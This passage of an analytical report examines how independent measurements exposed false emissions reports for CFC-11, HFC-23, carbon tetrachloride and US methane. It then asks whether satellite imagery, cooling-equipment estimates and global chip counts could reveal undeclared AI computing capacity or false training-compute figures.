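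Independence also depends on more than who pays. Scientists need to be able to take measurements without permission from whoever reports the emissions, and other people need to be able to check the data. Aircraft can measure methane without anyone entering a well site, but Sherwin and colleagues' data were anonymized, so outsiders could not use them to check individual companies. Similarly, China could not stop the measurements at Gosan and Hateruma, but outsiders could not freely download the detailed data.

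Publication is independent when nobody who dislikes a result can keep it private. CSIRO's 2015 warning went to a government, and the issue became an international scandal only after NOAA's team published in a journal three years later. AGAGE has no strict timetable for releasing data, and it holds back measurements of a new gas until a peer-reviewed paper on it has appeared. This is a sensible precaution against errors, but the public then depends on the scientists' judgment about when a result is ready.

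Access and the freedom to publish seem to matter more for exposing a false report than the source of funding. An industry-funded team that can measure and publish freely is much more likely to expose one than a publicly funded team that needs permission for either from whoever filed the report. The source of funding matters most when the funder can end the work, which over several decades is a risk with governments as well as companies.

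### How secure is the funding?

The Trump administration has twice proposed to end funding for NOAA's monitoring network. Its fiscal year 2026 budget document, released in June 2025, called for no funding for NOAA's climate research, Eos reported. Congress rejected this proposal. *Details on OAR Eliminations* (2025), from Senator Cantwell's office, lists the Global Monitoring Laboratory, which analyzes the flasks in Boulder, among the laboratories that would have closed. The laboratory's observatories include four of the five sites where flask sampling began in 1977.

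The administration tried again for fiscal year 2027, with a request that would cut $1.6 billion from NOAA's $6.2 billion budget and eliminate its research office, according to McKenzie (2026), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics. NOAA administrator Neil Jacobs told a House hearing in April 2026 that much of the agency's internal research would move to other offices. But the request would end funding for the monitoring network, including Mauna Loa, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*.

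Congress seems likely to refuse again. The House committee's bill would give NOAA about 1% less than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*. The Senate committee's draft would keep the research office and hold funding for most of its programs level or raise it slightly, according to Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026). As of mid-November 2026, the draft still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

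The work can stop even with an approved budget. In April 2026 a pause in federal grants led to furloughs at the Global Monitoring Laboratory, and staff returned only after the government released the money on April 16. A short interruption does little harm to the global CFC-11 record, because the gas is still in the air when sampling resumes. A long one would do more harm, because the laboratory could lose experienced staff and the overlap between instruments.

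AGAGE could continue without NOAA, but its funding is less independent than its science. NASA funds its core stations and the calibration work at Scripps, and NASA's budget is in the same spending bill as NOAA's. The administration wanted large cuts to NASA too, which the Senate draft also rejects. Both global networks therefore rely heavily on the US government. If it withdrew, the stations paid for by Japan, South Korea and others would lose much of what connects them. Gosan, for example, uses reference tanks calibrated at Scripps.

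Private funding avoids dependence on a legislature but has its own problems. The Environmental Defense Fund developed MethaneSAT, a methane-measuring satellite, largely with philanthropic money. It launched on March 4, 2024, to map emissions from regions that produce over 80% of the world's oil and gas, according to MacKay and colleagues. Controllers lost contact with it about 15 months later, in June 2025. On July 1, the group announced that the satellite had lost power and was probably not recoverable.

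The MethaneSAT mission ended because nobody could repair its only satellite, not because its donors had withdrawn their support. The donors had no obligation to buy another. When NOAA's mass spectrometer wore out, by contrast, staff replaced it in the laboratory while other instruments continued the record. The MethaneAIR jet can still repeat its flights over the United States, but unlike a satellite, it needs the government's permission to enter a country's airspace.

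## Which conditions did detection depend on, and when did it fail?

The three conditions usually credited for the CFC-11 finding all helped: the gas left a persistent signature, scientists independent of the reporters had measured it for decades, and models could tie the measurements to a source. But the methane surveys worked without a lasting trace, and four other conditions mattered at least as much. Dealing with a false report also takes three steps: researchers detect a gap between the report and the measurements, somebody names a source, and somebody corrects the figure or the conduct behind it. Several cases got through one of these steps and then stalled.

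### Were the usual three conditions necessary?

If CFC-11 broke down within a few days, NOAA's remote stations would have found almost none of it, and only stations near the factories could have recorded the increase. But methane plumes disperse within hours, and researchers still showed that the inventories were wrong. A trace only has to last long enough for somebody to observe it. If a leak lasts d days and an aircraft passes every T days, the chance of catching that leak is about d/T, up to a maximum of 100%. A weekly flight has a 43% chance of catching a three-day leak. If a site has ten such leaks in a year, at unrelated times, the chance of catching at least one is

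1 − (4/7)¹⁰ = 99.6%.

Repeated observation can therefore replace a lasting trace when the activity recurs. It works badly for something that happens once and ends quickly.

Detection depended more on independent monitoring. Some evidence of cheating came from other sources. Officials in Shandong were writing about illegal production by 2016, and foam makers admitted to EIA in 2018 that they used CFC-11. But EIA contacted the foam makers only after NOAA's researchers had reported the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, and it probably would not have known to look without the monitoring networks.

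The monitoring also has to be long-running if researchers need to detect a change in emissions. The case against the CFC-11 reports rested on such a change, which takes years of earlier readings to measure. The methane researchers measured emission rates fairly directly and could compare them with the inventory, so a two-hour flight could contradict the inventory for a basin that nobody had surveyed before.

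Detection did not require attribution models. A year before anyone published an inversion, which estimates emissions by region, researchers showed that CFC-11 production had gone unreported. A calculation that ignores location was enough to reveal the rise in emissions. EIA investigators found some of the users by telephoning foam companies. The inversions mainly added a regional total, which EIA's calls could not reliably provide. That total mattered because the Chinese government accepted that some illegal production existed and disputed only how much.

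### A figure or a ban to contradict

Outside measurements can expose a false report only if someone has reported a figure. For CFC-11, the ban would have been almost enough without reports, because new production outside the permitted uses broke the treaty whether or not a country declared it. But emitting methane is mostly legal. If neither the companies nor EPA had published any figures, the MethaneAIR flights would still have measured 7.9 million tonnes a year from oil and gas, but there would have been no official total for it to exceed.

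The US figures rely heavily on the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which EPA now wants to end. According to E&E News, Congress required the program in a spending law for fiscal year 2008, and EPA used its data to compile the national inventory. EPA's September 2025 proposal would suspend most oil and gas reporting and permanently drop 46 source categories (EPA 2026). If EPA adopts the whole proposal, no industry will have to submit data for 2025 (EPA 2025).

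As of mid-October 2026, the program was still legally in force, but EPA had postponed the deadline for 2025 reports twice. In February, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and left the rest of the proposal for later. Environmental groups sued in April, arguing that further delay would keep "vital information" from the public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026). On October 8, EPA moved the deadline to March 10, 2027, partly to give itself more time to consider comments on the proposal (EPA's *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (2026)).

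These reports matter because they are the first due under most of the 2024 rules meant to close the gaps in methane reporting. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists 2025 as the first affected year for all but one of the changes. The program has survived so far, but the reports that should have been more accurate have not come due.

State programs could replace only part of federal greenhouse gas reporting. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a law firm's review from summer 2026, found that at least nine state programs draw on the federal rules. California, Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington have protected their programs against a federal repeal, mostly by adopting the rules as they stood on a certain date. New Jersey has not, so its requirements for gas utilities could become obsolete. New York expects its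 first reports in June 2027. New Mexico, which has part of the Permian, the basin with the highest measured emissions, also says it will keep requiring reports. But the review describes no program in Texas, which has much of the rest of the basin. After a repeal, researchers could still measure methane there, but they would have fewer company reports to compare with their measurements.

### A link between the gas in the air and the figure in the report

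For CFC-11, the link between reported production and measured emissions is a model of the bank. Let P be a year's production, a the share of it that escapes during manufacture and foam blowing, B the bank, and r the share of the bank that leaks each year. Emissions are then

E = aP + rB.

Reported production was almost zero after 2009, so the reports implied emissions of about rB. Any excess points to hidden production of

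P = (E − rB) / a.

Uncertainty about a is one reason why estimates of hidden production vary so much. An error in the leakage rate r is more serious, because it can make an excess appear where there is none or hide a real one. For a bank of 1,200 Gg, changing r by one percentage point changes the estimated leakage by 12 Gg a year, nearly as much as the entire rise.

An earlier discrepancy in CFC-11 went unresolved largely for this reason. Emissions stayed near 54 Gg a year from 2002 to 2012, although assessments had expected them to fall as the bank shrank. Montzka and colleagues considered a bank that held 1,420 Gg in 2008 and leaked a constant 3.2% a year. It would have emitted 45 Gg in 2008 and 40 Gg in 2012. Actual emissions in 2012 were about 14 Gg higher than that, slightly more than the 13 Gg rise that caused an international scandal six years later.

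Nobody could base an accusation on this excess, because it was in the level of emissions and different assumptions could explain it. If the gas's lifetime is at the top of the plausible range, the one-box estimate for the decade is only 36 Gg a year, less than the bank alone would have emitted. A leakage rate that rose from 3.8% in 2008 to about 4.5% in 2012 would also have removed the discrepancy. There was also no supporting evidence yet from Mauna Loa. Montzka and colleagues wrote only that the slow decline suggested "a gap in our understanding" of the gas's sources and sinks.

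Later research makes an innocent explanation more likely for much of the excess. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the bank was larger than the assessments had assumed, and that it could account for much of the CFC-11 being emitted but not for the increase after 2012. Montzka's team later corrected its estimates for weather, and the corrected estimates fell by about 2% a year over the decade, so emissions were not as flat as they had seemed. Some illegal production took place before 2013, but the Shandong company that made 1,102 tonnes in 2011–2012 would have caused at most 0.6 Gg of immediate emissions. It would have taken more than 20 such plants to produce the whole excess. No one has established how much of the excess came from old foam and how much, if any, came from new gas.

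### HFC-23: a large gap with a simple link

HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Operators can destroy it, usually by burning, or let it escape. Very little of it goes into products, so the calculation needs almost no bank. If a country makes H tonnes of HCFC-22, each tonne yields w tonnes of HFC-23, and operators destroy a share d of that, emissions are

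E = wH(1 − d).

Suppose a country makes 600 Gg of HCFC-22 a year and w, the mass of HFC-23 produced per unit of HCFC-22, is 2.5%. Its factories then produce 15 Gg of HFC-23. If they destroy 95% of this by-product, 0.75 Gg escapes, compared with 9 Gg if they destroy only 40%. An observer could distinguish these two cases even with a rough measurement.

The level of HFC-23 emissions is also much more certain than that of CFC-11 emissions, because HFC-23 lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere. In 2018 the atmosphere contained roughly 390 Gg of HFC-23 and lost less than 2 Gg of it, so a 25% error in the lifetime would change the emissions estimate by only about 0.5 Gg.

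China and India, which make most of the world's HCFC-22, reported that their factories were destroying much more HFC-23 from 2015. Their reports implied that global emissions fell by 87% between 2014 and 2017. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) found that emissions had risen to 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg in 2018, the highest on record. A report of even half that would have been nearly nine standard deviations too low, before allowing for uncertainty in the report itself. Researchers therefore had much stronger grounds for rejecting these reports than the CFC-11 ones, and they didn't need to explain a subtle change in a trend.

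The global total could not show whether factories were destroying less HFC-23 than they claimed (a lower d) or making HCFC-22 that nobody had reported (a higher H). In *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, Hyeri Park and colleagues (2023) used measurements from Gosan to estimate that emissions from eastern China grew from 5.0 ± 0.4 Gg in 2008 to 9.5 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019. The region accounted for 47 ± 11% of the worldwide gap between measured and expected emissions in 2015–2019. Park's team thought known factories were a more likely source than secret ones, with operators either failing to destroy the gas or miscalculating how much they had destroyed.

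As with CFC-11, about half of the excess HFC-23 emissions had no known location. The correction was also much weaker. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam et al., 2024) found that global emissions fell from 17.3 ± 0.8 Gg in 2019 to 14.0 ± 0.9 Gg in 2023, which was still about five times what countries had reported for 2021. The Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, has required its parties since 2020 to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, a looser obligation than a ban. Parties now report these emissions factory by factory, but the stations measure whole regions, so researchers can tell that a region's reported total is too low without knowing which factory's entry is wrong.

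### Few innocent sources, or ones that researchers can separate

Carbon tetrachloride was a harder case because it has many possible sources. Companies may legally make it as a raw material, it forms by accident in the manufacture of other chlorinated chemicals, and it seeps from old landfills and contaminated soil. For years, countries' production reports implied that emissions should be close to zero, while atmospheric measurements indicated tens of gigagrams a year.

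In 2016 an international group of scientists narrowed the gap from both sides in the *SPARC Report on the Mystery of Carbon Tetrachloride*. They raised the estimated lifetime from 26 years to 33, having concluded that soils and oceans remove the gas more slowly than scientists had thought. At about 84 ppt, the atmosphere held some 2,200 Gg of carbon tetrachloride, and the total was shrinking by roughly 32 Gg a year. The one-box equation therefore gives emissions of

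2,200 / 26 − 32 = 53 Gg a year

with the old lifetime, and

2,200 / 33 − 32 = 35 Gg a year

with the new one. About a third of the apparent emissions had never existed. The group also added up industrial and other sources that countries had not had to report and arrived at about 20 Gg a year. What had looked like massive cheating was to a large extent a wrong lifetime and an incomplete list of sources.

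Lunt and colleagues' regional estimate of carbon tetrachloride emissions from China does not depend on the gas's atmospheric lifetime, and it was still well above the inventories. But that gap doesn't prove concealment either, because the Montreal Protocol does not require countries to report emissions of the gas, and inventories can easily miss accidental ones. Carbon tetrachloride became useful evidence of illegal production only when researchers compared it with CFC-11 and CFC-12.

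Other gases also helped to rule out innocent explanations for the rise in CFC-11 emissions. The same winds carry CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, and sunlight destroys all three in the stratosphere, so an atmospheric change that slowed CFC-11's decline should have affected the other two similarly. Montzka and colleagues found no changes as large or as sustained in any other long-lived gas, and the declines of CFC-12 and CFC-113 had been approaching the fastest rates their lifetimes allow. Methane researchers could separate sources easily in the Permian Basin, but less well where cattle and landfills are close to the wells.

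### A trace that the reporter cannot cheaply hide

Detection would have been much less likely if the reporters could easily have removed the evidence. With emissions, removing the evidence usually means complying. A factory that burns its HFC-23 before it reaches the air has done what the treaty requires, and a gas company that seals a leaking tank to avoid detection has stopped the leak. Makers of CFC-11 foam had even less control over the evidence, because the foam kept leaking gas after they sold it.

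Timing is an exception. MethaneAIR needs sunlight, and an operator who knew when it was coming could put off venting gas until it had left. The delay would cost very little and wouldn't change the year's emissions. There is no sign that operators did this during the surveys, but they had little reason to because the results carried no penalty. They would have more reason if the measurements determined a fee. Some Chinese foam makers did something similar when they hid their materials before inspections.

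A company or government that cannot hide the gas it emits may still be able to weaken the comparison between its report and outside measurements. Companies can lobby for a reporting method that gives lower figures, and a government can end the reporting program or stop paying for the monitoring. These steps can make a false report much harder to expose, even though the gas is still in the air.

### Why did detection not always lead to correction?

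CFC-11 emissions started to rise in 2013 and were back near their earlier level by 2019. Researchers were publishing methane discrepancies by 2014, but EPA did not adopt its main revision of the reporting methods until 2024, and the first reports under most of the new rules are due in March 2027, if the program still exists. The methane evidence was no weaker, but regulators and companies responded differently, probably because CFC-11 production was illegal and most methane emissions were not. The Chinese government could act against a small number of illegal producers without accepting the researchers' estimate of how much CFC-11 those producers had made. Correcting the methane figures means requiring a large, lawful industry to report higher emissions.

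Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, quotes an energy analyst who told a private trade meeting in 2023 that the revised rule would be a "major PR headache". The analyst added that "things that historically potentially had gone unreported will now have to be reported." EQT, a large gas producer, has since cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane emissions rose in 2025.

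It is unclear how much of the gap the new rule would close. According to Santarsiero, one consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported emissions would rise four- to tenfold, while another said in 2026 that reported emissions would rise by about 16%. Both forecasts may be right, since the higher one covers only some companies. But actual emissions are probably 1.4 to 1.8 times the official figure, so if the national total rose by 16%, that would close less than half of the gap.

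Companies also had a financial reason to resist. Congress had created a federal charge on methane emissions reported under subpart W, so a company that reported more could have owed more. In March 2025 President Trump signed a resolution that canceled the rule for collecting the charge, and a law in July postponed the charge to emissions reported for 2034 and later, according to EPA. The delay gives companies less reason to underreport, but it also gives the government less reason to insist on accurate figures.

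EPA has also proposed ending a program through which outside measurements can lead to repairs. Under the Super Emitter Program, the agency certifies third parties to report very large leaks, which operators then have to investigate. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the proposal on October 27, citing legal concerns and arguing that operators already get timely information in other ways. Some operators probably do, but unlike voluntary arrangements, the program does not rely on an operator's willingness to act on bad news about its own site. Better measurements alone are unlikely to prevent such rollbacks. *After a Decade of Efforts to Regulate Methane, the Trump Administration Promises New Rules* (Baddour, 2026) reports that Trump has rolled back or blocked efforts to cut the industry's methane in both of his terms.

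A country can also correct its reported emissions or reduce its actual emissions without doing both. Canada used atmospheric measurements to improve its emissions inventory, but this did not in itself stop any leaks. China reduced its CFC-11 emissions while continuing to dispute how large they had been.

| | CFC-11, 2002–2012 | CFC-11, 2013–2019 | US oil and gas methane | HFC-23 | Carbon tetrachloride |
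|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace lasts between observations | Yes | Yes | No, but leaks recur | Yes | Yes |
| Independent monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models can locate the source | In few regions | In few regions | For large plumes | In few regions | In few regions |
| Figure or ban to contradict | Yes | Yes | Yes, but at risk | Yes | For production only |
| Link from measurement to report | Too uncertain | Good enough for the rise | Direct | Simple | Weak |
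| Trace is costly to hide | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Innocent sources few or separable | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| **Gap detected** | Yes, but unexplained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but overestimated |
| **Source named** | No | About half | Regions and some sites | About half | Partly |
| **Correction** | None | Emissions fell | Rules revised, reports delayed | Small fall in emissions | Estimates revised |

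## Could outsiders find computing capacity that was never declared?

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, but a training run leaves almost nothing outside the building. The chips turn electricity into heat, the cooling system carries the heat away, and no record remains unless somebody measured the electricity or the heat at the time. Buildings, cooling units, substations and chips stay in place for years, whether or not anyone is using them. They are lasting evidence of a site's computing capacity, but they cannot show whether the chips were used or what for.

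Satellite images can sometimes show that a data center is operating. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers, covers a site in Inner Mongolia. Analysts concluded that one building was running in June 2025 partly because some of its cooling fans appeared with colored streaks, which turning fans leave in the image. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above some of the cooling towers. But each image shows only one moment, not the months between images. Capacity is also a poor guide to average use, since large AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their maximum power, according to Epoch AI.

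Construction is much easier to observe because it takes so long. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the first building opened more than two years after the land was cleared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the first sites in its database took, or are projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. An aircraft can detect a methane leak only while it is happening, but a satellite that photographs a building site every few months will record most of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site.

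### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database describes how analysts estimate a site's computing capacity from above. They first need a location, usually from news reports, company announcements or permits. They then look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse of the same size will have trucks and loading areas around it instead.

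The next step is to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Epoch AI's analysts compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit predict its capacity fairly well. Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much IT power a site can support. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other overheads:

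IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. They could check this against a permit document, which gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

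(144,480 / 3) × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is good evidence that analysts can work out the capacity of cooling towers from an image, but it does not confirm the IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only about 79 MW of IT power for each building at the site. The cooling capacity could be higher because some towers are spares or because the towers run below their nominal capacity. Anyone who assumed that the computers needed all 210.5 MW of cooling would have overestimated their power by a factor of more than two.

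Analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network. An Nvidia H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so 79 MW would supply roughly 54,000 of them. The newer B200 needs about 2,080 watts, so the same building would hold only 38,000. But each B200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the building would have the capacity of about 95,000 H100s.

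An image of the roof cannot show which chips are inside. Unless a company discloses the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying at about the time the building opened. Its estimates for Omaha show how much depends on this step:

| Building | Opening date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
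| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same power supply. If Google replaced the first building's chips with newer ones, that building's capacity could rise several times over without any change visible from outside.

### How accurate are the estimates?

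Epoch AI calculates that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW means the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. In the two cases where analysts learned a site's actual cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In others, its results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. However, the analysts had adjusted the model to fit these reference data, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Judging by the product specifications, the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

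An error of this size would let an operator leave a lot of capacity undeclared. Because the error is a multiple rather than a fixed number of megawatts, the discrepancy test has to use the ratio of the outside estimate to the declared figure. If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, two standard deviations correspond to a factor of about 1.7. An operator that declared 100 MW would therefore fail the test at k = 2 only if the outside estimate were about 170 MW or more. This accounts only for uncertainty about power, and uncertainty about the type of chip would widen the range further.

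Combining several sources can narrow the range of estimates for a data center's power. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power, including cooling, for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and its analysts settled on 147 MW. But some of the six came from direct reports of the site's power capacity. Using such reports makes sense when the aim is the best possible estimate, but a checker who relies on the operator's own figures has no independent number to compare with the operator's declaration. Images alone can leave a much wider range. For Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists gives Epoch AI's estimates as roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

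Permits have the same weakness, because they record what a company told a local authority it would install. At Colossus, permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. So outsiders have already found undeclared equipment at an AI data center by counting it from the air, but they knew where to look, and the turbines were large and stood outdoors.

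Companies can also overstate their progress. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear nearly complete until August. The builder may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a state relying on the announcement would have misjudged when the site could open.

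### What has the method missed?

The worst error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Its analysts calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin because they applied the formula for evaporative cooling towers to air-cooled condensers. They caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed an error that made the estimate 50% too high. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 MW of IT power for the site, about a quarter of the first result, and cites company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as images.

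The cooling model relies on counting visible cooling equipment, so it does not cover the standard data centers of Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips. These buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, analysts searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's. So a search can find sites that were not on anyone's list, at least when the searchers know the county and what the owner's buildings look like.

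Finding a site with no such clues is much harder. Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, relies heavily on sites that companies announced or others reported. The database is therefore better evidence that outsiders can measure known sites than that they can find secret ones. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold significant computing capacity.

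The evidence available to outsiders also varies by country. Many US local governments put permits online, but governments elsewhere may not. Analysts also look for substations, which usually stand in the open in the United States but are often hidden inside buildings in China.

### How small can a site be before it looks ordinary?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit at about 10 MW, which they treat as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They expect outsiders to be able to detect most sites above that size, mainly with satellites, and far fewer below it. The reason is again the cooling equipment:

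| Size of site | Typical cooling | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like many commercial buildings; fits in a 12-meter container |

Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, so they are normally found on large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore stands out. Air-cooled chillers don't attract the same attention because many other businesses use them.

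Electricity records could help outsiders find undeclared data centers, which draw a lot of power day and night. But aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A 1 MW data center is also hard to distinguish by its consumption, which resembles that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Outsiders would also need the cooperation of utilities, which own the records.

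The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin because it comes from one small study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The study did not test any site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to reliably estimate how often the program misses small data centers. If it recognized half of them, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

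Other evidence suggests that the limit is too optimistic. An Amazon building with tens of thousands of chips probably uses well over 10 MW, yet it lacks the cooling equipment that is supposed to reveal such sites. False alarms are another problem. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, ten of them undeclared data centers, a program that found all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Inspectors would have to check about 100 ordinary buildings for every data center they found. All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection.

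Even if the smallest building that satellites can pick out, measured in megawatts, stays the same, more computing capacity will also fit below that limit each year as hardware becomes more efficient. Ten megawatts supplies about 7,000 H100 chips. At the efficiency of Google's third Omaha building, the same power supports the equivalent of about 14,000 H100s. At the efficiency projected for the fifth building, it supports about 51,000, roughly seven times the first figure.

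### Counting the world's chips

Researchers detected unreported CFC-11 from the global total before they knew where it came from. The equivalent for AI is to subtract the chips with a known owner from all the chips that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million have an identified owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to "other" owners.

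These are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Researchers have identified an owner for 15.7 million of the chips, but that does not mean anyone has located them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates ownership by dividing the sellers' revenue among the buyers. For example, Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. The identified owners seem to be just seven companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 14.3 million chips, or 71% of the total. Adding about 850,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave and 550,000 for xAI brings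 the sum to 15.7 million.

The chip count is a weaker check than the CFC-11 balance because nobody can measure the world's chips directly. The total depends on what the sellers tell their investors. Like the trade records under the Montreal Protocol, the count can help catch a buyer who underreports, but not a seller who leaves chips out of its own accounts.

Subtracting one large number from another also magnifies errors. If the total is wrong by 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, the "other" category changes by 30%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an error of this size. In April 2026, its researchers found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "other", which had inflated that category and the total by about a million. This bookkeeping mistake could have led an outsider to falsely accuse someone of hiding data centers.

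### What is in the remainder?

Most of the unidentified chips probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that run their own models, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Some chips may not be running yet, because they are counted as soon as they are sold to a server manufacturer, and installation can take weeks or months longer.

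Owning AI chips is usually legal, unlike making CFC-11, and no general rule requires owners to declare them. The 4.5 million therefore don't contradict anyone's report, but they do show how much capacity could exist without outsiders knowing who has it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder with more work, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, since the AI data center with the most computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But a site that large would need hundreds of megawatts and satellites would probably find it, so the missing capacity is unlikely to be all in one place.

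Chip smuggling is a real test of whether the count can reveal undeclared capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025. It assumes that none came from the largest customers, so the smuggled chips should be among the 3.4 million in the "other" category. They would make up about a fifth of that category, with a range of 9% to 48%.

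Yet the evidence for the smuggling came from indictments and journalists' investigations, not from the global count. Together, these covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the rest, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and they considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The unexplained remainder in the global count was large enough to include all the smuggled chips, but too uncertain to show that it did.

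A count works better for a single company. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The gap of about 50,000, more than a third of the imports, is too large to dismiss as an estimating error, although it does not prove that the missing chips went to China. Finding the gap required import records and access to the buildings, not satellite images. An outsider would rarely have both the records and the access.

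## Could outsiders show that a reported training-compute figure is false?

Even a perfect count of the chips at a site would not let outsiders check most compute reports. It would show how much training a developer could have done, but regulators want to know how much it did. This is like knowing the width of every pipe in an oil field but not how much gas is leaking. Outsiders can sometimes show that a reported figure is too high, but regulators mostly worry about figures that are too low.

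### How much training could a site have done?

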